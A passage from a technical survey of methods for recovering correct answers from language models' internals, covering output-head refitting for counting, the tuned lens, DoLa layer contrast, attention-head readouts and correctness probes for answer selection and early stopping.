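The rank is the right digit's place among all tokens when the head reads the final layer. Training the feed-forward layers worked best, which suggests that routing wasn't the main fault, because these layers can't move information between positions, although they can affect what later attention layers pick up. Garcia argues that training them improved the model's general capacity, while training the queries and values improved the routing, since the right digit ranked much higher after the queries and values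 were trained. But training the keys produced the best rank and the worst accuracy, so rank is a weak guide here. The 63.5% for queries and values is far below the 94.5% to 97.0% reported elsewhere in the study for counting alone, and Garcia doesn't explain the difference.

The model may write a space before its number, which would probably explain how it reaches 96.0% accuracy when the digit has a rank of 3,384. The digit can rank low at the first position and still be the top-ranked token at the next. Before refitting any rows, an engineer should check which token the model answers with, as Peng and Nuchged had to do for the speech model that always put a parenthesis before its letter.

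### Other accounts of the counting failure

Two ICML 2026 studies locate the failure in different places. In *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues attribute it to the output head. They report that models compute single-digit counts correctly and that the counts stay decodable through the final layer, but that the head's digit weights are orthogonal to them. They used their probe results to guide a LoRA correction to the head. It changed about 0.001% of the parameters, improved single-digit counting by up to 80% across six models, and preserved the models' general abilities. Garcia's diagnosis is similar, and Garcia's results show how much such a gain can depend on whether the test compares only the digits or lets the model write freely.

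In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra examined larger counts in two models with about 30 billion parameters. Small counts produced well-separated hidden states, but large ones became compressed and unstable near the output. The average states for neighbouring large counts were three to six times closer together than those for neighbouring small counts. Suppressing feed-forward blocks in the late layers raised accuracy on large counts by up to 20% without lowering accuracy on small ones. In these models, the last layers seem to degrade a count that earlier layers represented more clearly. A new head would have to magnify the small differences between crowded states, which would also magnify their noise.

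The third account concerns how a count normally reaches the output. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that forcing the hidden state to a different value along the count direction left the answer unchanged. The answer depended instead on the directions of the head's rows for the digits. Over the last quarter of the network, the directions that varied with the count rotated toward those rows, and the cosines between the two sets rose from 0.05–0.49 to 0.14–0.72. A low cosine in an early layer therefore doesn't indicate a fault, because later layers may still convert the count into the form the head reads. Counting fails if that conversion is incomplete, and either new rows or better late layers could compensate.

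### Small heads for fixed choices

A typed-decision model reads a text, a question and a fixed list of options, and returns a probability for each option instead of generating text. In September 2026 TypeSafe announced Jev, a closed model of this kind, and many open versions followed. Their heads ranged from the original output-head rows for the answer letters to small networks with 27 million weights.

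*Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (Rastogi, 2026) compares five of these heads on Qwen3-0.6B, using the same training data and recipe for each. The table gives their accuracy on new questions from the 15 training sources and on questions from five sources not used in training.

| Head | New weights | Familiar sources | New sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original letter rows, frozen | 0 | 81.6% | 79.4% |
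| Letter rows, trained | 0.26 million | 81.3% | 76.4% |
| Cosine between question and option | 0.53 million | 82.0% | 78.0% |
| Scaled dot product with a small correction network | 1.05 million | 82.0% | 76.5% |
| Joint network over all questions and options | 27.3 million | 81.9% | 76.1% |

The cosine head compares the hidden state at the end of the question with the state at the end of each option, and it took half as long to run as the largest head. On familiar sources, the best and worst heads were less than a point apart. Moving the cosine head from the 0.6-billion-parameter model to a 4-billion-parameter one helped much more, adding 4 points on familiar sources and 11 on new ones.

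The frozen letter rows' lead on new sources came from Belebele, a reading-comprehension test with options labelled A to D, where they scored 76.1% against the cosine head's 66.3%. When Rastogi replaced the capital letters with arbitrary symbols at test time, their score fell to 59.3%. The pretrained rows evidently contain useful information about capital letters as answer labels. A head that starts from random weights lacks this information, and a large enough change to the original rows may erase it.

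Weng, Liu and colleagues (*Our Own Jev*, 2026) tested whether the letter rows need training. They trained models with 1 billion and 2 billion parameters twice each, once with the 26 letter rows frozen and once with them trainable. On 7,371 test items, training the rows added 0.41 points at both sizes, too little to distinguish from zero. Two nearly identical runs of the 2-billion-parameter model differed by 1.1 points, so the experiment could not have detected a benefit much smaller than 1.5 points.

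A new head can also fail on questions it wasn't trained on. Weng and colleagues' in-house judge of coding sessions used a head that compared the hidden state at the decision point with the states of the options. In the 27-billion-parameter version, this head was trained from scratch on two yes/no questions. That version got 14% on a question with eight options, where guessing would give 12.5%. A released 4-billion-parameter model from kev, the open project on which the judge was built, got 59% without training on these sessions.

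These results don't show that the head is unimportant when the features are frozen, because both studies also trained LoRA additions throughout the network, which let the hidden states adapt to whichever head was used. In Garcia's LoRA runs, the hidden states also changed to suit the original digit rows. The original rows are a sensible default if the network can be trained at all, but the head's fit matters much more when the network has to stay frozen, because only the head can adapt.

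### How the head learns during pretraining

A head can lag behind the hidden states because it has to learn too. He and colleagues split the change in a token's logit between two training checkpoints into three parts:

Δz_v = Δh · w_v + h · Δw_v + Δh · Δw_v

The first term comes from a change in the hidden state h, the second from a change in the token's row w_v, and the third from both changing together. During training, the update from each prediction moves the row of the correct next token toward the current hidden state and moves the other rows away from it.

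In three Pythia models, the output head's rows reorganized most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. Around the start of this period, a probe on the final hidden state of Pythia-6.9B classified sentence subjects as singular or plural almost perfectly, but the model's choice between verb forms was still at chance.

He and colleagues also decoded those early states with the heads of other intermediate checkpoints, and none of them did better. So the head was not simply late, since even more developed heads could not read the subject's number from states this young. For ordinary next-word prediction, the head clearly was behind. Giving Pythia-1B's states at step 256 the head from step 1,000 lowered the prediction loss by 1.50 nats. (A nat is a unit of log-probability, and 1.50 of them make the correct token about 4.5 times as likely on average.)

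The researchers trained small models that differed only in the head's learning rate. The gap between a probe and the model's output closed by step 1,024 at the normal rate and at four times that rate, and by step 2,048 at a quarter of the normal rate. Early in training, the model with the highest head learning rate had a loss 1.20 nats lower than the model with the normal rate, but the final losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. The researchers ran each setting only once, and the head held about 42% of these models' parameters, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B. Because the hidden states changed along with the head, the experiment doesn't isolate the head's contribution as a refit on frozen features would.

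Most of this general lag is gone by the end of pretraining, so refitting the whole head of a finished model helps little. The remaining gaps tend to be on particular tasks.

Garcia has a plausible account of how such a gap could persist for counting. The row for "3" is trained on every context in which a 3 comes next, and most of those are things like dates and lists. In one test, training the digit rows on arithmetic for 3,000 steps left their cosine with the count direction almost unchanged and lowered counting accuracy from 24.5% to 18.0%. Training them on counting raised the cosine from 0.007 to 0.028 and accuracy to 51.5%. Refitting a head requires examples of the actual task, since other uses of the same tokens may not help.

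### Hazards in a language model

Some language models use one matrix both as the output head and as the input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the network. In such a model, changing the output row for "3" also changes how the network processes every 3 in the prompt, so the features are no longer frozen. Copying the affected rows into a separate output layer and training only the copy avoids this problem, as Weng and colleagues did with their letter rows. The three model families in Garcia's study keep the two matrices separate, so the problem didn't arise.

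Competition from other tokens affects any repair used in free text. A token's logit depends on the length of its row in the output head as well as the row's direction, and Qwen3-8B's digit rows are shorter than those of 84% of its vocabulary. When Garcia doubled or tripled the length of the digit rows without changing their direction, accuracy over the whole vocabulary rose from 0% to 26.5%. That almost matched the 26.8% the model reached in the same test when restricted to digits. Lengthening the rows helps digits compete with other tokens but doesn't help the model choose the right digit.

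A non-digit token can still win even when an edit moves the digit scores correctly. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, replacing one component of Gemma-4-26B's hidden state with that of another prompt put the other prompt's digit ahead of the remaining digits in all 17 cases, but the model still emitted a non-digit token. Training rows to outscore every other token can also reduce accuracy. When Garcia did this for addition, which the model already handled well, accuracy over the whole vocabulary fell from 88.7% to 56.0%. It is safer to use the new rows only at the answer position and only for the task they were trained on.

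New rows may also fail when the prompt format changes. Rows that Garcia trained on artificial passages lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy in chat format from 91% to 45.6%. Rows trained on ordinary prose didn't help with the artificial passages. The probe directions for the two formats had a cosine similarity of only 0.114, so the model apparently encodes the same count differently in each. Balanced training data should therefore cover every format the model will answer in.

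The last hazard comes from the head being linear. If the rows of a matrix H are hidden states of d numbers each, and W is the head's weight matrix, then their logits are H Wᵀ, whose rank can't exceed d. When d is 4,096, the scores of 150,000 tokens therefore can't all vary independently. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck. Garcia's online summary of *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* also cites work by Godey and Artzi, which found that the head suppresses 95% to 99% of the training signal passing back through it.

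With only nine answers, the rank limit itself is no obstacle, because eight independent differences are enough to put nine scores in any order. But a linear head can still fail on ordered answers. Suppose an engineer aligned the digit rows with a count direction c, so that the row for digit k became a + kc. The scores would be

z_k = a · h + k (c · h)

These either rise steadily from 1 to 9 or fall steadily, so the answer would always be 1 or 9. To choose the whole number nearest to an estimated count x, the head needs different scores:

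z_k = kx − k²/2

The score xk − k²/2 is the part of −(x − k)²/2 that depends on k, so it is highest for the digit k closest to x. Aligning the rows of the output head with the count is not enough without the −k²/2 term, which has to come from a separate constant for each digit or from a part of the hidden state that barely varies.

This could explain a pattern in Garcia's results. After Garcia retrained the rows, accuracy was 92% to 100% for counts of 1 and 2, fell to 31% for 7, and rose again to 72% for 9. These figures come from a test that compared only the nine digits, which counts against Garcia's explanation that other tokens were competing with the right answer. The digit 9 also did better than 4 through 8 despite facing the strongest competition in the full vocabulary. In another of Garcia's tests, a nine-way classifier was right every time, which suggests that a linear head can get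 the middle digits right. Before concluding that the frozen features are what limits accuracy, an engineer should add a constant for each answer and check each answer's accuracy separately.

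## Decoding from earlier layers and attention heads

A refitted head can use only the evidence that reaches the last hidden state. If later layers weaken or replace the right answer, it makes sense to read the answer earlier in the model. Researchers have tried decoding an intermediate layer, subtracting an earlier layer's prediction from the final one, and reading the choice from attention heads that compare the options.

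### The tuned lens

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) identified two problems with the logit lens, which reads intermediate states through the model's own output head.

The later layers may add nearly the same vector to every hidden state, and the output head works properly only with that vector. Without it, the logit lens systematically favours some tokens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average prediction differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models compared differed by only 0.0068 bits.

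The format of the hidden states also drifts from layer to layer, so the output head can decode early ones incorrectly. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens often just repeated the input token.

The tuned lens corrects both problems with an affine map for each layer:

logit lens: z = W norm(h_l)
tuned lens: z = W norm(A_l h_l + b_l)

Here norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its head. The vector b_l stands in for what the later layers add on average, and the matrix A_l converts layer l's format into the one the head expects. To train them, Belrose and colleagues froze the model, ran it on ordinary text, and minimized the KL divergence between the model's final distribution p and the lens's distribution q:

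KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p_v log(p_v / q_v)

Training the lens requires no labels and takes less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. The lens relies on much the same information as the model. At one layer of Pythia-410M, the directions whose removal most affected the lens also tended to affect the model most, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

The tuned lens is trained on ordinary text to predict the model's own output, including its errors, whereas a labelled probe is trained on right answers. The lens is most likely to be more accurate than the model on unusual inputs, where the later layers do something they rarely did on the lens's training text.

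### When later layers copy a mistake

Misleading examples in a prompt are one such input. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models classification tasks with up to 40 worked examples. In the misleading prompts, every example was labeled wrongly and consistently, so all positive reviews might be labeled "negative". They then used the logit lens to read answers from intermediate layers and set a threshold for each answer at its median probability.

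In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and misleading examples, but the two diverged sharply at a particular depth. In GPT-J, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. The table shows average accuracy over 14 datasets when the answer came from the full model or from an earlier layer.

| Model | Layer read | Misleading examples, full model | Misleading examples, earlier layer | Correct examples, full model | Correct examples, earlier layer |
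|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 16 | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 30 | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32 | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

Only GPT-J's gain is large compared with the standard errors of about 1.5 points. Even for GPT-J, decoding early recovers only about a third of the accuracy lost to misleading examples, and it lowers accuracy by 1.5 points when the examples are correct. An engineer who can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart would therefore benefit only if more than about 13% of prompts were misleading.

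Misleading prompts reduced GPT-J's accuracy mostly through attention. Switching off the model's late attention heads raised accuracy on these prompts to 47.6%, while switching off its late feed-forward layers raised it only to 38.0%. Halawi and colleagues found heads that attended to earlier examples of the same class and copied their false labels. Removing five of these heads closed 39% of the accuracy gap between correct and misleading prompts, with little loss of accuracy on correct ones.

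Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two models the logit lens could not decode. Accuracy with misleading examples again peaked at an early layer, then fell to chance by the last layer. The effect depends on the labels having their own meaning. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", early layers did no better than chance on film reviews, presumably because the model could learn what A and B stood for only from the false examples.

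### Contrasting two layers

DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, uses an earlier layer as a reference instead of taking the answer from it. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, proposed it to reduce factual errors. For each new token, the software does the following:

1. It applies the output head to the last layer and to a set of earlier candidate layers, which gives each layer j a distribution q_j over the next token.
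2. It picks the candidate layer M whose distribution differs most from the final distribution q_N.
3. It keeps only plausible tokens, meaning those with q_N(v) ≥ α · max q_N, where α is usually 0.1.
4. It gives each remaining token the score log q_N(v) − log q_M(v) and applies softmax.

The second step uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure the difference between q_N and q_j. This divergence equals ½ KL(q_N ‖ m) + ½ KL(q_j ‖ m), where m is the average of the two distributions, and is zero when they are identical.

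Suppose a model with a vocabulary of only three tokens has to name the capital of Washington state. The candidate layers are 8 and 16.

| Token | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Last layer | log(last / layer 8) | Probability under DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.50 | −0.46 | 0.22 |
| Olympia | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.46 | +0.83 | 0.78 |
| banana | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | +1.39 | 0 |

Layer 8 diverges from the last layer by 0.048 and layer 16 by only 0.001, so DoLa contrasts the last layer with layer 8. The plausibility threshold is 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05, which excludes "banana". Without that threshold, "banana" would have scored highest, because its probability grew fourfold from a very low start. Of the two remaining tokens, "Olympia" gained probability between the layers and "Seattle" lost it, so DoLa correctly picks "Olympia".

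The method assumes that early layers supply plausible-sounding words and later layers add the facts. Chuang and colleagues based this partly on observations of the 32-layer LLaMA-7B. When the model was about to write a name or a date, its predictions were still changing in the last few layers, but for words like "was" and "the" they settled in the middle layers. However, a word can become more probable in later layers and still be wrong. If the question had been about Washington's largest city and the probabilities had been the same, the method would have replaced the correct answer, Seattle, with a wrong one.

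In 2023, Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. DoLa raised the combined score for truthful and informative answers by 12 to 17 points across four LLaMA models, and slowed generation by at most 8%. They also reported that contrasting layers did not help a small GPT-2, and suggested that only large models store distinct knowledge in different layers.

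### DoLa on other models

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested DoLa on ten models from seven families. They tried several sets of candidate layers and values of α and reported the best combination for each model, a choice that favours DoLa. The table gives accuracy on TruthfulQA questions with one right option, and on FACTOR, where the model picks the true continuation of a news passage.

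| Model | TruthfulQA, unmodified | TruthfulQA, DoLa | FACTOR, unmodified | FACTOR, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26% | 32% | 58% | 63% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23% | 26% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% | 32% | 76% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 32% | 32% | 76% | 76% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44% | 39% | 82% | 82% |

The clear gains were mostly limited to Llama 1, the model family Chuang and colleagues used for their main tests. DoLa also mostly scored near or below the unmodified model in an evaluation of KAPPA, a method that edits hidden states.

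Part of the original improvement came from the way Chuang and colleagues scored multiple-choice answers. They added up the differences from the fourth step without applying softmax, instead of adding up the tokens' log-probabilities, which are never positive. Da Silva and colleagues found that these differences were positive, so every extra token raised an answer's total. This favored the right answer, which in TruthfulQA is often the longest. For Llama 1 7B, the share of probability on true answers rose from 41% to 64% with the original scoring, but only to 52% with softmax.

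They also reproduced the effect without contrasting any layers. For Llama 3 8B, making all the final logits positive, adding 20 to each and skipping the softmax raised the same measure from 49% to 65%. DoLa with correct scoring left it at 49%.

Da Silva and colleagues argue that the method's central assumption fails in most models. Using the logit lens, they found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers were both low in the early layers and began to rise at the same layer. Early layers therefore provide little information about which answer the later layers favoured.

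*PruneCD* (2025) reports a related problem in which DoLa often picks the earliest layer available. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the early distributions that DoLa used had an average entropy of 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the full model. A perfectly even distribution over that model's 128,256 tokens has an entropy of 11.76 nats, so if the reported figure is in nats, the early distributions were nearly even. Contrasting with an even distribution adds the same constant to every token's score, which leaves the tokens' relative probabilities unchanged. This could explain why DoLa made so little difference to Llama 3.

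A stronger contrast between layers can turn correct answers into errors. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested 24 versions of layer contrast on 200 confident errors and 200 confident correct answers, and required each version to preserve at least 97% of the correct answers. The best versions had a net gain of only 2 to 4 correct answers. One setting for Mistral-7B corrected 3 errors but made 6 correct answers wrong. When the researchers subtracted a late layer's raw scores more strongly in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, only 1% of the correct answers stayed correct. They attribute the failure to middle layers holding little information about rare facts, so subtracting those layers mostly adds noise.

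### Using more layers, or a better reference

Several later methods try to improve the choice of reference layer. *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that no single layer suits every token, so it measures how each token's prediction develops across layers. SLED, a baseline in *LayerCake* (2025), also tracks how the logits change from layer to layer and uses this to adjust the output.

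*PruneCD* skips a few layers (6, 7, 9 and 12 in one example) and runs the rest of the model to the end. This produces a weaker model whose predictions are still sharp enough to serve as a contrast.

*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) uses attention patterns to choose the reference layer, and reports results equal to or better than DoLa's on TruthfulQA and FACTOR. It does not test free-form answers. On models where DoLa does no better than ordinary decoding, matching DoLa is not an improvement, so the unmodified model is a more informative baseline.

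### Reading the choice from an attention head

Attention heads in each layer move information between token positions. A head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for every earlier one, then takes the most information from positions whose keys have a large dot product with the query. On a multiple-choice question, some heads attend mainly to one option and copy its label to a later position.

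Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, read the answer directly from such a head. For option i, the score is

S_i = q_last · k_i

where q_last is the head's query at the last token of the prompt and k_i is its key at the line break after option i. By that point, the model has processed the whole option. Most current models rotate queries and keys according to their positions before comparing them. The method leaves out this rotation, so that an option's distance from the end of the prompt doesn't affect its score. The highest score gives the answer.

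To find a suitable head, Tulchinskii and colleagues scored every head on 500 labelled questions, kept the most accurate one, and tested it on the other 9,500 from the same dataset. They also chose heads using an artificial task that needs no knowledge, in which the model has to find a given word among the options. These heads worked well on exam questions and reading comprehension but less well on the other two datasets. A third method used unlabelled questions to find heads that attend strongly to the options and vary in which one they attend to most. It ranked one of the best heads in LLaMA-3.1-8B near the top, along with some inaccurate ones.

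The next table compares the model's choice of letter with that of its best head, for prompts without worked examples. The task in HellaSwag is to pick the most sensible continuation of a text, and HaluDialogue is about made-up claims in conversations.

| Model | MMLU | CosmosQA (reading) | HellaSwag | HaluDialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 59.1% → 62.5% | 80.7% → 84.2% | 39.2% → 64.0% | 51.5% → 56.1% |
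| LLaMA-3-70B | 75.3% → 74.5% | 82.0% → 87.6% | 82.5% → 82.1% | 44.3% → 67.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 72.9% → 75.9% | 88.9% → 91.3% | 69.5% → 85.2% | 18.9% → 68.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B Instruct | 73.8% → 79.4% | 83.4% → 94.7% | 74.7% → 86.7% | 62.9% → 78.8% |

Reading the answer from an attention head helped most where the model's own answers were poor. Every question had six options, including "None of the above" and "I don't know", which were never correct, so random guessing would score about 17%. LLaMA-3.1-70B scored barely higher on HaluDialogue, at 18.9%, although the correct option could be read from one of its heads most of the time. LLaMA-3-70B already did well on MMLU and HellaSwag, and reading the answer from a head slightly lowered its scores.

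These heads also affect the model's own answer. When all the heads that chose options better than chance were switched off in LLaMA-3.1-8B, its accuracy fell almost to chance. The best heads on real datasets were between layers 12 and 21 of 32, so the middle layers contained evidence for the correct answer, some of which did not reach the output.

Simpler methods might recover part of the same lost accuracy. PriDe, which removes a model's preference for particular answer letters, narrowed the gap with the heads for LLaMA-3.1-8B. With worked examples in the prompt, it slightly outperformed them, though its benefit varied between models and datasets. Tulchinskii and colleagues used 500 labelled questions to choose a head, and the same questions would be enough to fit an offset for each letter or a regularized probe. Without those baselines, the large gains don't show that reading the answer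 from a head is necessary.

A chosen head may also depend on the format of the question. Tulchinskii and colleagues report that their heads work whatever symbols label the options. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) found that in Qwen2.5-VL, which accepts images, the attention of four heads that copy options varied with the labels. The two studies measured different things, since attention includes the position-dependent rotation and Tulchinskii and colleagues' measure does not, but an engineer should still retest a head whenever the labels change.

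### When an earlier reading is worth trying

Decoding from an earlier layer helps if the right answer's probability peaks before the last layer and later layers then overwrite the answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found this in models counting the letters in a word. Probes could decode the count, but the last layers suppressed it. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention lowered the right answer's probability by about 9 percentage points on average, its feed-forward part by another 8, and the previous layer's feed-forward part by 4. The vision models that reported the familiar count instead of the one in the picture showed a similar pattern.

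In other models, earlier layers usually don't contain a better answer to decode. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) found that most wrong answers formed at about the depth where right answers first appear, and then stayed the same through the remaining layers.

Later layers can also correct earlier ones. In *Wrong Before Right* (2026), the middle layers of some language models leaned towards a wrong answer, which the late layers then corrected. Weakening the late layers exposed errors mainly on those questions, though the pattern was not statistically significant when the models wrote freely. The study also shows that a scoring fault can make it look as if a model has lost the right answer. On the study's free-text questions, Llama-8B's accuracy was 54% when a fixed rule extracted the letter and 85% when the researchers scored the meaning of the response.

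An engineer can tell these cases apart by plotting accuracy at every layer on labelled questions. Each layer needs its own thresholds, since the logit lens has a different bias at each depth. If accuracy peaks at an earlier layer, the engineer should choose the layer using one set of questions, then count how many answers decoding from it corrects and spoils on another set.

Even if the right answer ranks first at some layer, an engineer would have to know the answer to pick that layer. The right answer can also rank first by chance. If a model's top-ranked option changed at random across layers, often enough to amount to five independent draws from four options, the right answer would rank first at least once in 76% of questions.

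*The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) compares the hidden state, token probabilities and leading candidates at each layer with those at the last. Engineers who stop at an earlier layer to save time need these to match. When the goal is to correct a model's answers, decoding from an earlier layer makes no difference if its leading answer is the same as the last layer's.

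The choice of lens can also affect the diagnosis. An earlier version of *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a study of why models give wrong answers when the right one is decodable, sorted whole models into types. The current version drops that classification because it rested on a distorted readout, and judges each failure separately instead. It also checks with three different readouts that an answer can be decodable from a model's middle layers without being the one the model selects.

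## Using a probe to choose an answer, stop or abstain

Moving a threshold, refitting the head and reading an earlier layer all change the scores that determine an answer. This is easiest when the possible answers are few and known in advance. When a model writes freely, an engineer can instead let it write as usual and use a probe on its hidden states to pick one of several sampled answers, end a chain of reasoning early, or withhold an answer that is probably wrong.

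### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

To choose between answers, a probe only has to score right ones higher than wrong ones. *Inside-Out* turns this into a definition of knowledge. For a question, a set of plausible answers and some method of scoring them,

K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

An external score uses only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score can also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score has a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

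In one example, the researchers asked Gemma-2-9B which company produces the Volvo B58. Volvo Buses makes a bus called the B58, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table compares three ways of scoring the candidate answers. For P(True), the researchers showed the model a candidate answer, asked whether it was correct, and used the probability the model assigned to the word "True" as the score.

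| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model would usually write "BMW", and even P(True) gives "BMW Group" and "Volvo Buses" the same score. Only the probe ranks the right answer above the wrong one in all eight pairs.

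The full study covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had another language model label them as right or wrong, and added the correct answer if it was not among them. They trained a linear probe on separate questions. In all 12 combinations of model and question type, the probe had a higher K than any external score. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B.

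P(True) was the best external score every time. Asking a model to check each candidate can therefore recover part of what it leaves out of its answers, without access to its hidden states.

### Choosing among samples

A 40% gap in K could be a rise from 0.5 to 0.7, and it does not mean 40% more correct answers. *Inside-Out* shows this with a practical test that samples 1,000 answers and returns the one with the highest score. The figures below are averages over the three models.

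| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most frequent sampled answer | 22.0% |
| Most probable sampled answer | 22.3% |
| Sampled answer with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| The same, with the correct answer always among the candidates | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the sampled answers | 44.3% |

The probe beat greedy decoding by 2.5 points, a relative gain of 12%. Almost half of the gain came from the extra sampling, since choosing the most probable sampled answer gained 1.1 points. The comparison leaves out P(True), so it doesn't show how much of the remaining gain requires a probe.

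For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong, so even a perfect method of choosing among them could answer only about 44% correctly. When at least one sample was right, the probe chose a right answer only a little more than half the time.

Choosing the best of many candidates is harder than ranking a pair. Suppose a right answer competes with 50 different wrong ones, and each has an independent 2% chance of outscoring it. The probe ranks 98% of the pairs correctly, but the right answer comes first only 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. Drawing more samples can therefore lower accuracy if most of the new answers are wrong.

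Answers that the model never generated but the probe would have ranked first account for about 9% of the questions. More sampling would rarely help in such cases. If an answer has probability π of appearing in each sample, the chance that it appears at least once in n samples is

1 − (1 − π)ⁿ

With π = 0.00001, the chance of drawing the right answer at least once is 1% for 1,000 samples, and it takes about 69,000 samples to reach 50%. A deployed system cannot obtain the 32.0% in the table, because someone who knew the right answer had to add it to the candidates. A search engine or a second model could propose more candidates, but the probe would then have to judge kinds of answers it may not have seen in training.

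Orgad and colleagues found larger gains with only 30 samples per question when they compared the probe's choice with a majority vote, which returns the most frequent answer. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, Math contains arithmetic word problems, and WinoBias tests whether gender stereotypes affect how a model interprets pronouns. The arrows go from the majority vote's accuracy to the probe's.

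| Model | TriviaQA | Math | WinoBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65% → 62% | 49% → 60% | 62% → 83% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 67% → 71% | 57% → 70% | 77% → 79% |
| Llama-3-8B | 68% → 68% | 62% → 70% | 66% → 84% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 71% → 73% | 91% → 91% | 76% → 83% |

The probe won nine of the twelve comparisons, tied two and lost one. Majority voting is still an essential baseline because it needs neither labels nor hidden states. For Mistral-7B on Math, greedy decoding reached 25%, voting added 24 points to that, and the probe added 35.

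The probe also introduces errors that the average hides. When asked which Welsh town became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7B Instruct answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once, and the probe correctly chose "Blaenavon". Across all TriviaQA questions where one wrong answer dominated but the right one appeared at least once, the probe chose correctly 53% of the time, while a majority vote always failed. But when the right answer dominated without being unanimous, the probe was right 89% of the time and the vote 99%. The software has no way to distinguish these two kinds of question, because the model strongly prefers one answer in both.

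The probe's accuracy also depends on which token it reads. Orgad and colleagues got the best results from the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B Instruct on TriviaQA, a probe on these tokens detected errors with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the response. A deployed selector therefore needs a way to find the answer within the text.

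When Orgad and colleagues trained one of these probes on one dataset and tested it on another, it rarely detected errors better than a simple score computed from the answer's logits. The exceptions were mostly pairs of datasets that call for similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. They present answer selection as a diagnostic tool rather than a finished remedy. Selection leaves the model unchanged, whereas training a model to raise its probe score could teach it to write wrong answers that score well.

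### Stopping at a right answer

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before answering, and often keep checking after they have reached the right answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, used a probe to end this process early. They built the probe as follows:

1. They split each chain of reasoning wherever a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new attempt.
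2. Another language model found the intermediate answer in each part and compared it with the correct one.
3. A small neural network learned to predict whether that answer was right from the last layer's hidden state at the end of the part.

At test time, the software returned the first intermediate answer to which the probe gave a probability above a chosen threshold. Without early stopping, R1-Distill-Llama-8B got 88.6% of 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset right. A threshold of 0.90 saved 19% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy. A threshold of 0.85 saved about 24% and reduced accuracy by 0.4 points, or about two problems. At 0.80, accuracy fell to 87.4%. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave an accuracy of only about 82.5% for a similar number of tokens.

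A correctness probe could in principle raise accuracy by stopping a model before it abandons a correct answer, but the reported gains were only in efficiency. The fixed stopping point is also a weak baseline, and a classifier applied to the written reasoning would be a stronger one.

These thresholds mean what they appear to mean only if the probe is calibrated, so that about 85% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.85 are right. Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far a probe departs from this. The researcher groups the answers by predicted probability and computes

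ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b, N is the total number, acc_b is the share that are right, and conf_b is the average predicted probability. An ECE of 0.28 means that the predicted probabilities differ from the actual accuracy by 28 percentage points on average.

Zhang and colleagues measured ranking and calibration when they moved a probe to a new dataset. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, AIME very hard competition problems, and KnowLogic logic questions. Each cell gives the AUC, with the ECE in brackets.

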